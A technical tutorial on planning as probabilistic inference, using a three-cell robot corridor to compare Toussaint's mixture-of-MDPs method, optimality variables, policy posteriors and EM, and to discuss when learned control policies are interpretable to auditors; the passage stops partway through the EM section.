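# Planning as probabilistic inference, and when learned control policies are interpretable

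## What is planning by inference, and what would make a policy interpretable?

Planning by inference is a family of methods in artificial intelligence and control theory for working out what an agent should do. These methods start with a probabilistic model of the agent and its surroundings, assume that the agent succeeded, and compute which actions probably led to that success. Conventional planning methods instead search for the actions that earn the most reward. The algorithms used in planning by inference come from fields such as speech recognition and image processing, where the same kind of calculation recovers a word or a picture from noisy measurements.

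The approach is also relevant to people who have to check automated decisions. A person builds the model and names most of its variables, so a decision rule derived from it might be easier to read than one stored in the weights of a neural network. Whether it is easier depends on what "read" means, which needs a careful definition.

### A robot, a corridor and a dock

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a charging dock in an alcove above cell 3. The robot starts in cell 2 and can go left, right or up. Each move works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It also stays where it is if it moves into a wall, such as by going up from cell 1 or 2. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1, and the robot then stays there and earns nothing more.

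This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states (here the three cells and the dock), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so how the robot reached cell 2 doesn't affect what happens next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A sensible policy for the corridor is to go right in cells 1 and 2 and up in cell 3.

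To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual one is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, docking on the second move gives a return of 0.9, and docking on the third gives 0.81. *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) defines solving an MDP as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The classical method uses Bellman's equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Under the sensible policy, the value V of cell 3 satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.98. The same reasoning gives about 0.86 for cell 2.

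We can also draw the corridor as a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN), a graph of random variables repeated at each time step, with arrows showing direct dependence between variables. Each step has nodes for the cell, the action and the reward. The arrow from cell to action represents the policy. The arrows from cell and action to the next cell represent the transition probabilities, and those from cell and action to the reward show that the reward depends on both.

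Before the robot moves, its future cells and actions are hidden variables in the model, which we have to infer because nobody has observed them. We can treat "the robot is in the dock after three moves" as if it were an observation. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to this observation under a given policy. It is 0.14 if the robot picks among its three actions at random, and 0.90 under the sensible policy.

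So far the robot knows which cell it is in. Suppose instead it has only a sensor for the alcove's opening, which fires with probability 0.9 in cell 3 and 0.1 in cell 2. The task is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent sees only through noisy or incomplete observations. Say the robot started in cell 2 and has tried once to go right. Before any sensor reading, the probability that it is in cell 3 is 0.8. If the sensor fires, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.97. If it does not fire, the probability drops to 0.31.

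A posterior is the distribution over hidden variables after conditioning on what was observed. The belief state is the posterior over the world's state, given all past observations and actions. Toussaint points out in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* that the belief state contains all the information in the observations that is relevant to acting optimally, whereas the latest sensor reading alone is usually not enough to act on. A substitute that takes less computation is a finite-state controller, a policy that carries information from one step to the next in a memory variable with a fixed, finite number of possible values.

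### Assume success, then infer the actions

A calculation on the corridor, with the cell visible again, shows the central idea. Suppose the robot chooses each of its three moves at random, so "right", "up" and "left" each start with probability one third of being the first move. Now suppose that the robot is in the dock after three moves. Given that outcome, we can calculate how probable each first move was.

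Of the 27 possible action sequences, only seven can end in the dock. Weighting each by its chance of getting there gives the posterior over the first move: 79% for right, 17% for up and 3% for left. Conditioning on success thus identifies the correct first move without a search. Toussaint describes the assumed success as a "mental observation" of a future event, which constrains every variable between the present and that event, including the actions.

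The posterior for "right" is only 79%, although going right is plainly best, because it weights each first move by how often success follows, and success sometimes follows a poor move. A robot that wastes its first move on "up" can still dock if its next two moves go well. Better moves later make that mistake easier to recover from. If only the first move is random and the other two follow the sensible policy, the posterior for "right" drops to 54%. A single pass of inference therefore favours the better action but still gives weight to worse ones, and the probabilities depend on the policy the robot will follow later. Toussaint feeds the result back into the policy using expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring hidden variables and refitting parameters to them.

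### From influence diagrams to Attias

Turning reward into something one can observe is an older idea than this use of it. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) starts from influence diagrams, which are graphs of chance variables with added nodes for decisions and one for value. Algorithms for plain probabilistic networks could not handle the added nodes, so Cooper turned the decisions into ordinary random variables and replaced the value node with a true-or-false variable V. The probability that V is true is the original value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

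His example has two actions and an unobserved condition. The four possible values are 4, −1, −3 and 7; adding 3 and dividing by 10 turns them into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. Given the available evidence, the first action makes V true with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.38. Undoing the rescaling for the first action gives 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1, the same expected value that a conventional influence-diagram method finds. This linear rescaling preserves the ranking, so the action most likely to make V true also has the highest expected value.

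Cooper's procedure can use any network algorithm, exact or approximate, to make decisions, but the inference only scores the options. The procedure tries each option in turn, and when there are several decisions, it unfolds a decision tree and works backward from the last one. Toussaint notes that a process with no set end has no last decision to start from.

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) mapped an existing learning rule, Hinton's relative payoff procedure, onto a form of EM. This let them prove that, in certain circumstances, the rule raises the mean return even when it changes the parameters by large amounts. The result covers only immediate rewards, so it does not apply even to the corridor example, where the robot has to make one unrewarded move before it can earn anything.

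Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, extended inference to sequences. He treated actions as hidden variables with their own prior distributions and computed their posterior, conditioned on reaching a goal state within a specified number of steps. Khardon and Sanner (2017), in *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, show why this is a reasonable thing to compute. By Bayes' rule,

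P(actions | goal, start) = P(goal | actions, start) × P(actions | start) / P(goal | start).

If every action sequence is equally probable beforehand, only the first factor on the right varies between sequences. The most probable sequence given the goal is then the one that makes the goal most probable.

Toussaint and colleagues identified two problems that this leaves unsolved. First, someone has to fix the horizon, the number of steps, in advance, with no principled way to choose it. In the corridor, a horizon of one makes success impossible from cell 2, so there is no success to condition on. Second, success counts the same whether it comes early or late. With a horizon of twenty, docking on the second move counts no more than docking on the twentieth, whereas a discounted return would favor the earlier docking.

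The other, more serious gap is that the most probable action sequence need not maximise expected return. In the corridor with three moves, the best fixed sequences are right-right-up and right-up-up, and each reaches the dock with probability 0.77. The sensible policy reaches it with probability 0.90, because it repeats a move that failed and goes on once a move has worked. A fixed sequence commits the robot to its moves before it can see whether they work. Khardon and Sanner describe a direct repair that gives every time step a separate action variable for each possible state. The corridor needs three variables per step, but the number becomes unmanageable when a state is made up of many features.

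"Planning as inference" has referred to several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compared them in *What type of inference is planning?* and found that, when outcomes are random, planning matches none of the standard types of inference. One standard type, marginal maximum-a-posteriori inference, finds the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over states. The standard types work adequately only when there is little randomness. If the robot's moves never failed, for example, right-then-up would dock with certainty, and the fixed sequence would do as well as the best policy. Although the best fixed sequence can be worse than the best policy, it is harder to find. The fixed-sequence problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, while finding the best policy is tractable as long as one can list the states.

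Inferring the policy itself, rather than a sequence of actions, closes both of Attias's gaps. Toussaint and colleagues did this by treating the policy as a parameter to fit and the horizon as a random variable. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, made the policy a hidden variable and weighted each deterministic policy by the exponential of its expected return. In one of his examples, two policies have expected returns of 0 and 1, which gives them posterior probabilities of 27% and 73%. An agent that acts by drawing a policy from this posterior will follow the worse one about a quarter of the time. Tolpin interprets the spread as uncertainty about what the agent prefers, and the size of the rewards as the strength of the preference. Multiplying the rewards by ten reduces the 27% to below 0.01%. This interpretation is coherent, but it means that the units of reward affect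 behaviour, which they do not when an agent maximises expected return.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what?

None of this shows that anyone can understand the resulting policy. Discussions of interpretability usually start with Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). In a passage quoted in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between a model's formal objective and the real-world goals of the people who use it. The corridor has such a mismatch because its reward counts only docking, while the building's owner may also care whether the robot ever gets stuck in cell 1.

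If interpretations exist to serve goals that the formal objective omits, then whether a policy is interpretable depends on whose goals they are. An engineer who has the transition probabilities can learn things from a policy that a night porter cannot, but the porter may only need to know which way the robot will go next. A policy is therefore interpretable for a stated reader and task if that reader can predict, explain and check its behaviour by reading its parts. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, copied the behaviour of expert neural networks into small programs and compared kinds of policy using automatic proxies for human understanding. No single kind gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance across tasks, which is some empirical support for defining interpretability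 relative to a task.

Lipton also separates two properties that the word "interpretable" covers, and *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) restates them. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole model and arrive at its output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Kohler and colleagues report that researchers lack a clear definition of interpretability for policies but agree on simulatability, which for a policy means understanding what action it takes in a given state.

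A policy can be decomposable or simulatable without being both. A table that lists an action for each of a million cells is decomposable, since every entry means "in this cell, do that", but nobody can hold the whole table in mind. A controller with two memory values, 0 and 1, and a table of eight rules for changing memory and choosing actions is simulatable, since anyone can work through the rules with a pencil, but they may still have no idea what it means for the memory to be 1.

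Which property matters depends on what the reader is trying to do, and we focus on readers who are auditors. An audit here consists of four tasks, and the corridor policy (right, right, up) illustrates what each involves.

- Predict an action. In cell 3 the robot will go up. Simulating the policy is enough.
- Bound the chance of failure. The robot fails to dock within three moves with probability 0.10. The policy alone does not give this number; the auditor also needs the transition probabilities.
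- Find a fault. Suppose the entry for cell 1 says "left" by mistake. A robot that starts in cell 2 never enters cell 1 under this policy, so any number of test runs from there would look perfect. Someone reading the table would see the error at once.
- Confirm a repair. After changing that entry to "right", the auditor checks that a robot starting in cell 1 now docks within three moves with probability 0.51, where before it never docked, and that behaviour from cell 2 is as it was.

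The last two tasks depend largely on decomposability. The auditor can recognise "left" as a fault only by knowing that the entry is about cell 1 and that cell 1 is a dead end. If the same mistake were in a rule about memory value 1, the auditor could trace its consequences step by step but could not tell whether the rule was wrong.

A policy found by inference might be easier to interpret if it inherits readable variables from the model that produced it. In a DBN, the designer decides what the cell, the action and the sensor reading stand for, and inference doesn't change those meanings. For a memory variable, however, the designer chooses only how many values it can take, and the fitting procedure determines what each value does. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout the controller doesn't change the likelihood of reaching the dock, so the labels themselves carry no meaning. After fitting,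 memory value 1 may correspond to "probably beside the alcove", or to a mixture of circumstances that no short phrase covers.

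## When is maximising reward the same as maximising a likelihood?

An expected return is a sum with one term per time step, but the likelihood of a series of observations in a Markov model is usually a product with one factor per step. Any exact translation of planning into inference has to deal with this mismatch, and Toussaint and colleagues mention two ways to do it. The one they adopt is to observe a single reward at a randomly chosen time, which reproduces the expected return exactly. The other is to exponentiate the rewards, since a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. Much later work uses exponentials, which can change which action is best when outcomes are random.

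### A single reward at a random time

Toussaint and Storkey (2006) proved the exact version in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*. They start with an ordinary MDP and a policy π and, for each T = 0, 1, 2, …, add a copy of the MDP that stops at step T. Each copy has the same starting state, transition probabilities and policy, but its only reward is a binary signal, r̂, emitted at step T. The probability that r̂ equals 1 is the original MDP's reward for the state and action at that step, so for now all rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

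The stopping time T is itself random, with

P(T) = (1 − γ)γᵀ,

which sums to 1 over all T. Together the copies and this distribution form a mixture of finite-time MDPs. Its likelihood is the probability that r̂ = 1 when nobody knows which copy is running.

The proof takes two steps. First, a copy behaves exactly like the original MDP up to the moment it stops, so the probability of the signal given T is the original's expected reward at step T:

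P(r̂ = 1 | T; π) = E[r_T; π].

Second, average this over T:

P(r̂ = 1; π) = Σ_T (1 − γ)γᵀ E[r_T; π] = (1 − γ) V(π),

where V(π) is the expected return. The factor 1 − γ is positive and does not depend on the policy. Any two policies therefore have the same order by likelihood as by expected return, and the best policy by one measure is the best by the other. In the corridor, the sensible policy's expected return from cell 2 is about 0.86, so its likelihood is about 0.086.

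An example with γ = 0.9 shows how the random stopping time T has the same effect as discounting. Steps are numbered from 0, and reaching the goal is worth 1. Plan A always reaches the goal at step 2. Plan B reaches it at step 1 with probability 0.85 and otherwise never does. Plan A has a return of 0.9² = 0.81, and plan B has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. In the mixture, T = 2 has probability 0.081, and plan A then always produces the signal, so its likelihood is 0.081. T = 1 has probability 0.09, and plan B then produces the signal with probability 0.85, so its likelihood is 0.0765. If the stopping time were fixed in advance, the comparison would depend entirely on which time was chosen, because only plan B can produce a signal at step 1 and only plan A can produce one at step 2.

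Plan A never fails, even though its likelihood is only 0.081. The likelihood is not a success rate; it is low because a randomly chosen step is rarely the one step that gives a reward. Toussaint and colleagues relate the random stopping time to an old interpretation of discounting, in which the agent has probability 1 − γ of dying after every step. In their version, the signal indicates whether the agent then goes to heaven or hell.

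Rewards at neighbouring steps of an MDP are usually correlated, but the mixture loses this correlation because each possible reward time belongs to a separate copy. As Toussaint and colleagues point out, this does not affect the expected return, which depends only on the expected reward at each step, but it does matter to an auditor who wants to bound the chance of failure. Suppose one policy earns 1 at both of two steps with probability one half, and otherwise earns nothing. Another always earns 1 at exactly one of the two steps, chosen by a coin toss. Both have an expected reward of one half at each step, so their likelihoods are identical, yet the first policy earns nothing half the time.

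The mixture also gives a posterior over T, the probability that a successful run had each possible length. Toussaint and colleagues computed it for a maze of 15 by 20 cells whose walls are traps. Three routes lead to the goal: a short, narrow aisle, a longer route through a doorway, and a safe route that is longer still. The posterior has several peaks, each at the typical length of a route, and the area under a peak reflects how often that route succeeds. Even when the policy was a random walk, the posterior showed longer alternatives to the direct route of about 15 steps. A value function would not have shown them, because it gives only one number per state.

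The proof doesn't require the policy to see the state, so the same two steps work for a policy with a memory variable in a POMDP, the case Toussaint and colleagues go on to solve. The theorem concerns only what to maximise, not whether an algorithm such as EM finds the maximum.

### What the theorem assumes about the model and the rewards

The theorem takes the starting, transition and reward probabilities as given. One can estimate them from experience, but then the policy with the highest likelihood is the best policy for the estimated model. If that model overstates how often the robot's moves work, every likelihood computed from it will reflect that error.

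Rewards outside the range from 0 to 1 need rescaling. Toussaint and colleagues use

R̂ = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

which subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the range. Dividing by a positive number leaves the order of policies unchanged, as in Cooper's rescaling. Subtracting R_min amounts to adding a constant c to the reward at every step, and this is safe only under a further condition. If the process never ends, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, which again leaves the order alone. If the process stops after n steps, it adds only c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). A policy that takes longer to finish then collects more of the constant.

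Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each move until it docks, which ends the task. It can also rest, for a reward of −0.5 per step. With γ = 0.9 and moves that always work, docking in two moves has a return of −1.9, and resting forever has a return of −5. Rewards run from −1 to 0, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 adds 1 to each. A move now earns 0 and a rest earns 0.5. If the designer treats the task as over once the robot docks and gives no further reward, resting forever has a return of 5, while docking, previously the best policy, has a return of 0, the lowest possible.

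Treating the dock as a state that the robot occupies forever, and giving it the same offset as everything else, fixes the problem. The robot then receives a reward of 1 per step after docking. Docking in two moves gives a return of 0.81/0.1 = 8.1, resting still gives 5, and the gap of 3.1 is the same as before rescaling. A fixed horizon has the same effect, as long as every policy receives the offset at every step up to the horizon.

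Without discounting, γ = 1 and the formula for P(T) gives zero for every T. Toussaint and colleagues instead make T uniform over a very long but finite range, so the likelihood is proportional to the expected total reward within that range.

### Optimality variables

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the exponential construction. Each time step gets its own invented binary observation, the optimality variable O_t, with

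P(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)),

where s_t is the state and a_t the action. Planning then means conditioning on every one of these variables being 1. The horizon is finite, and actions start out equally probable.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this definition requires rewards of zero or less. Levine avoids this restriction by subtracting the largest possible reward, or by treating exp(r) as a weight instead of a probability. With a fixed number of steps, the subtraction multiplies every trajectory's weight by the same number, so their relative weights stay the same.

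Multiplying the factors gives the posterior over trajectories, where a trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions:

P(trajectory | all O_t = 1) ∝ P(trajectory's state transitions) × exp(total reward).

If the dynamics are deterministic, the first factor is the same for every feasible trajectory. The best trajectory is then the one with the highest total reward, as in ordinary planning, and it is also the most probable. The others become exponentially less probable as their reward falls.

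To get a policy, one works backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the log of the probability that all remaining optimality variables equal 1, given state s and action a, and let V(s) be the same quantity before choosing the action. Leaving out a constant for the number of actions,

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)).

This behaves like a softened maximum. For two actions with Q-values of 10 and 0 it gives 10.00005, almost exactly the maximum, but for values of 1 and 0 it gives 1.31. With deterministic dynamics, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the next state. Apart from the softened maximum, this is Bellman's equation. With random dynamics it becomes

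Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

whereas Bellman's equation would have E[V(s′)]. The exponential of a large value dwarfs that of a small one, so a single very good outcome can dominate the average even if it is unlikely. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking.

### A sure reward against a lottery

A choice between two actions illustrates the error. The first action gives a reward of 1 for certain. The second gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 0.75. An agent that maximises expected reward chooses the first action.

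Conditioning on optimality gives the sure payment a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the lottery a weight of 0.25 × e³ + 0.75 × e⁰ = 5.77. Normalising these weights gives the agent a 0.68 probability of choosing the lottery. This mistake doesn't arise in the mixture of finite-time MDPs because it only rescales rewards linearly. Dividing by 3 gives the sure payment a value of 0.33 and the lottery 0.25, so the sure payment still ranks higher.

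The error arises because conditioning changes the lottery's odds as well as the agent's action. Given that the agent chose the lottery and the optimality variable is 1, the probability that the lottery paid out is 0.25 × e³/5.77 = 0.87. The posterior therefore describes a world in which the lottery is a good bet because it pays out 87% of the time, while the real lottery pays out 25% of the time. Levine attributes this to exact conditioning, which lets the agent influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty that grows with their distance from the true dynamics.

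Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed. Instead of computing the posterior exactly, one looks for the closest distribution to it among those that a real agent could produce by choosing a policy π. Write p for the posterior over trajectories, and q for the trajectories that π generates under the true dynamics. Minimising the KL divergence from q to p means maximising

−KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log p − log q].

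Both logarithms contain the true transition probabilities, which cancel. Up to a constant, what remains is

E_q[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t))].

The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy, which is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when it picks uniformly at random. The objective is therefore the expected return plus a bonus for randomness, and maximising it is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. In statistical terms, this is variational inference, which replaces an intractable or unsuitable distribution with the nearest member of a convenient family.

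For a single decision, the best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. The weights are now e¹ = 2.72 for the sure payment and e^0.75 = 2.12 for the lottery. The agent correctly favours the sure payment, but still takes the lottery 44% of the time. Compared with always taking the sure payment, this lowers expected reward by 0.11 and adds an entropy bonus of 0.69.

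Dividing all rewards by a temperature α has the same effect as multiplying the entropy bonus by α. With the dynamics held fixed, the policy approaches the one that maximises expected return as α approaches zero, and at α = 0.1 the agent takes the sure payment 92% of the time. Under exact conditioning, lowering α to 0.1 makes the policy worse. The odds in favour of the lottery rise to more than a hundred million to one, because scaling up the rewards also gives more weight to lucky outcomes.

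A single temperature cannot make exact conditioning both risk-neutral and decisive. Raising the temperature partly corrects exact conditioning, because the sure payment has the larger weight once the rewards have shrunk to about a quarter of their size. But the weights are then almost equal. With rewards at a tenth of their size, the agent would choose the sure payment only 50.4% of the time.

What a reader can conclude from a policy's probabilities depends on the policy's objective. A 44% chance of taking the worse action would be a fault in a policy meant to maximise expected reward, but it is intended in an entropy-regularised policy.

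### Which kind of inference is planning?

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues separate the lottery's two problems, the taste for risk and the randomised choice. They express each kind of inference as a search for a distribution q over states and actions. The first term of the objective is always the average under q of the log transition probabilities plus λ times the rewards, where λ is a positive number that sets the attitude to risk. The kinds of inference differ only in the entropy term they add to this.

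The corridor shows the consequences. Suppose the robot has three moves and the assumed observation is that it ends in the dock.

| Type of inference | Entropy that earns credit | What it finds | Result in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The world's and the policy's | The average over all action sequences | 0.14 |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | None | The most probable successful trajectory | 0.64 |
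| Marginal MAP | All, less the entropy of the action sequence | The best fixed sequence of actions | 0.77 |
| Planning | The world's only | The best policy | 0.90 |

The MAP result of 0.64 is the probability that "right" works and then "up" works. It is the same whatever the robot's third move is, so MAP inference gives no reason to repeat "up" in case the first attempt fails. Marginal MAP adds up the probabilities of all the ways a sequence can succeed, so it favours repeating a move.

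Marginal MAP still falls short of planning because it subtracts the entropy of the whole action sequence. Under the sensible policy, the robot's second move depends on whether its first one worked. The robot's current cell determines each action, but the sequence cannot be predicted without knowing which cells the robot will reach, so its entropy is positive. Subtracting that entropy in effect penalises the policy for reacting to events. The planning credit subtracts only the entropy of each action given the current state, which is zero for the sensible policy.

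Using the planning credit stops the agent from randomising, but it does not by itself remove the taste for risk. The quantity that planning inference maximises is

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)],

and with λ = 1 the lottery still wins, by 1.75 to 1. Expected return comes back only in the limit as λ approaches zero. In that limit any difference between the dynamics in q and the true dynamics incurs an unbounded penalty, so q has to use the true ones, just as in Levine's remedy. The search then becomes a linear program that researchers already used for solving MDPs.

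The same analysis explains how exact conditioning on optimality differs from maximising expected return. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that marginal inference is equivalent to planning with a risk parameter λ and an entropy bonus of weight 1/λ. Exact conditioning sets λ to 1, so its objective includes both risk sensitivity and an entropy bonus.

They also describe Toussaint and Storkey's method as exact. But they would rather call it planning as learning, because EM adjusts a model's parameters and inference normally keeps them fixed. They note that a hidden "selector" variable connected to all the rewards could have replaced their exponentials. In the mixture, the random stopping time T serves as this selector.

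The effect of choosing one type of inference over another depends on how random the environment is. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small MDPs with random dynamics and an all-or-nothing reward at the end. They measured randomness from 0, where each action has only one possible result, to 1, where the next state is completely unpredictable. When randomness was low, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better than value belief propagation, their approximate algorithm for planning inference. When randomness was high, value belief propagation did better than every other type, including those that compute the wrong quantity for planning exactly.

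These MDPs test whether a method can react to events but reveal little about risk. If the total reward can take only two values, the expected exponential increases with the probability of success, so every value of λ ranks policies in the same order. Taking exponentials could reverse the ranking in the lottery only because there was a third possible reward, the prize of 3.

In another experiment, the agent could give up some reward to make its environment less demanding, so that it had less need to react. Value belief propagation did not take this option and earned a reward of 1. A competing planner that approximates marginal MAP took it to avoid having to react, and earned 0.33.

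Value belief propagation was then tested on six problem domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. In the four domains that scored below 0.05 for randomness, it was competitive with the best earlier methods. In the other two, which scored 0.18 and 0.23, it clearly outperformed the leading marginal-MAP planner. Its largest advantage was on artificially generated MDPs that were more random than any of the competition domains. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to converge.

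### A posterior over policies

Tolpin avoids the lottery error by averaging rewards over possible outcomes before exponentiating. With optimality variables, one exponentiates the reward of each outcome first and then averages. Because Tolpin's weights depend on expected returns, his method does not infer chance events, and lucky outcomes do not inflate a policy's apparent value.

His first example is a bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent picks one of several actions, and action i gives a reward of 1 with probability r_i and 0 otherwise. The posterior over policies gives action i a weight of exp(r_i), the same as in entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. Optimality variables give it a weight of e × r_i + (1 − r_i). If two actions have reward probabilities of 0.5 and 0, the better one gets a probability of 0.62 from the posterior over policies and 0.65 from optimality variables.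 The difference is small, and when rewards are only 0 or 1 the two methods always rank the actions in the same order. But in the lottery, Tolpin's weights are 2.72 and 2.12, so his method ranks the sure payment first, while optimality variables rank it second.

His example shows how the posterior over policies differs from entropy regularisation. An agent can stop and collect a reward of 1, or continue for no reward. Continuing returns it to the same state with probability ρ and otherwise ends the episode. The two policies, stopping and continuing, have expected returns of 1 and 0, and the posterior gives stopping a probability of 0.73 whatever ρ is.

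Entropy regularisation gives a different answer when the agent can come back. The softened Bellman equation for the state's value is

V = log(exp(ρV) + exp(1)).

With ρ = 0.5 the solution is V ≈ 1.60, even though no run can have a total reward above 1. The excess comes from the entropy bonus, which the agent receives again each time it returns to the state and makes another random choice. The probability of stopping falls to 0.55.

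Tolpin attributes the difference to commitment. A deterministic policy drawn from the posterior takes the same action on every visit to a state, while an entropy-regularised policy chooses again each time. But the agent is committed only if it draws one policy and keeps it. If it samples from the per-state probabilities on every visit, which is how Tolpin describes execution, it has a second chance to stop after choosing to continue. It then collects the reward 84% of the time instead of 73%.

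Tolpin's grid-world experiments show both effects in larger problems. He compared his method with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used entropy-regularised algorithm. Near the edges of the grid, Soft Actor-Critic chose actions directed at the boundary, which add randomness to the policy. An auditor who did not know about the entropy bonus could easily mistake this for a fault in the robot's map.

The other effect appeared in a small, slippery grid with a swamp (reward −5) close to the direct route to a goal (reward +5). Tolpin's algorithm simulates several candidate policies and gives more weight to those that earn more reward. When all candidates faced the same chance events, the inferred policy mostly moved away from the swamp. When each candidate faced its own chance events, the inferred policy often took the short route past the swamp, because the algorithm could not distinguish good policies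 from those that had taken the dangerous route and been lucky. The exact definition excludes this lottery error, but the approximation reintroduces it.

### When the agent does not know the model

In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the exponential constructions ignore the agent's uncertainty about its environment. In reinforcement learning, the agent normally starts without a model and learns one by acting, so an action can be worth taking for what it reveals, even if its expected reward is low.

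Their example is a bandit with N actions that the agent plays many times. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with enough rounds left tries action 2 once. If the reward is +2, the agent keeps choosing action 2, and otherwise it switches to action 1 for good. If action 2 gives −2, the agent gets 3 less total reward than if it had chosen action 1 from the start, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss.

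Suppose the agent thinks the two possibilities for action 2 are equally likely. The expected reward of action 2 is then 0, so an agent that weights actions by exponentiated expected reward gives it a weight of 1 and each of the other actions a weight of nearly e. With ten actions, the agent tries action 2 about once in 25 rounds. If it multiplies the rewards by 10 to reduce its random mistakes, it tries action 2 about once in 200,000 rounds. Scaling up the rewards brings entropy-regularised planning closer to maximum return when the model is known, but here, where the model is unknown, it almost stops the agent from learning.

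O'Donoghue and colleagues contrast this with Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. In each round the agent draws one model at random according to its current beliefs and takes the best action for that model. In the bandit, it tries action 2 with probability one half in every round until it learns that action's reward. Its average loss is 2, compared with 1.5 for trying action 2 immediately, and its worst-case loss matches the optimum of 3. Tolpin describes his own method as a form of Thompson sampling, but his posterior represents uncertainty about preferences in a fixed model, so it gives the agent no reason to find out the reward for action 2.

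The objection applies when the model is learned from data that the agent's own actions produced. It doesn't apply to planning in a known model, which is the only case the mixture theorem is meant to cover. For a learned model, the correct treatment is in principle still inference, over everything the agent might observe and how it would respond. But O'Donoghue and colleagues note that the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps considered, so practical methods have to approximate.

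They propose repairing the exponential construction with a small change that makes it equivalent to K-learning, an algorithm O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, and they prove performance guarantees for the repaired version. The bandit example suggests why exponentials can help once they account for uncertainty about the model. Exponentiating the reward of action 2 under each possible model and averaging the results gives it a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 3.76, more than that of any other action. Averaging exponentials over the outcomes of a lottery was a mistake because the agent can't influence its luck, but averaging them over possible models leads it to try actions that might be very good, and one trial of action 2 permanently settles which model is correct.

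Active inference, an approach from theoretical neuroscience, builds curiosity into the objective. Tolpin describes it as choosing actions by approximate Bayesian inference in a model that includes preferences over outcomes. The preferences form a probability distribution over observations, and the log of that probability serves as the reward. In its usual form, the agent scores a plan by this expected reward plus the information it expects to gain about whatever is still hidden. In the bandit, trying action 2 settles a 50/50 uncertainty, a gain of log 2 = 0.69, so for an agent that looks one round ahead, action 2 scores 0.69 and action 1 scores 1. If all rewards were half as large, action 2 would win by 0.69 to 0.5. Whether the agent explores can therefore depend on the units of reward, and unless it plans further ahead, the number of rounds in which it could use the information has no effect.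 The information bonus also changes decisions in a fully known model. Watching the lottery resolve yields 0.56 of information, which raises the lottery's score to 1.31, above that of the sure payment, although the agent cannot use what it learns.

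## How does expectation-maximisation learn a controller with memory?

The mixture of finite-time MDPs defines the likelihood that planning should maximise, and expectation-maximisation (EM) is a way to maximise it. If the designer had a large record of successful runs, they could fit a policy by setting the probability of each action in a state to the share of visits to that state on which the robot took it. No such record exists before the robot has moved, so the E-step calculates the counts that the record would contain on average under the current policy. The M-step then sets the policy to match those counts. Successful runs under the new policy would have different average counts, so EM repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

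### Messages from both ends of a run

The E-step works with two sets of numbers, which the literature calls messages. The forward message αₜ(s) is the probability that the robot is in state s after t steps. It begins with the known starting distribution, and each message follows from the one before:

αₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ_s P(s′ | s) αₜ(s),

where P(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′, averaged over the policy's choice of action. The backward message β_τ(s) is the probability that the success signal comes exactly τ steps later, given that the robot is now in s. For τ = 0 it is the expected reward of whatever the policy does in s, and after that

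β_τ(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) β_τ₋₁(s′).

In the corridor, with the cells visible and the sensible policy (right, right, up), the first few messages are:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₀ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α₁ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| β₀ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| β₁ | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |

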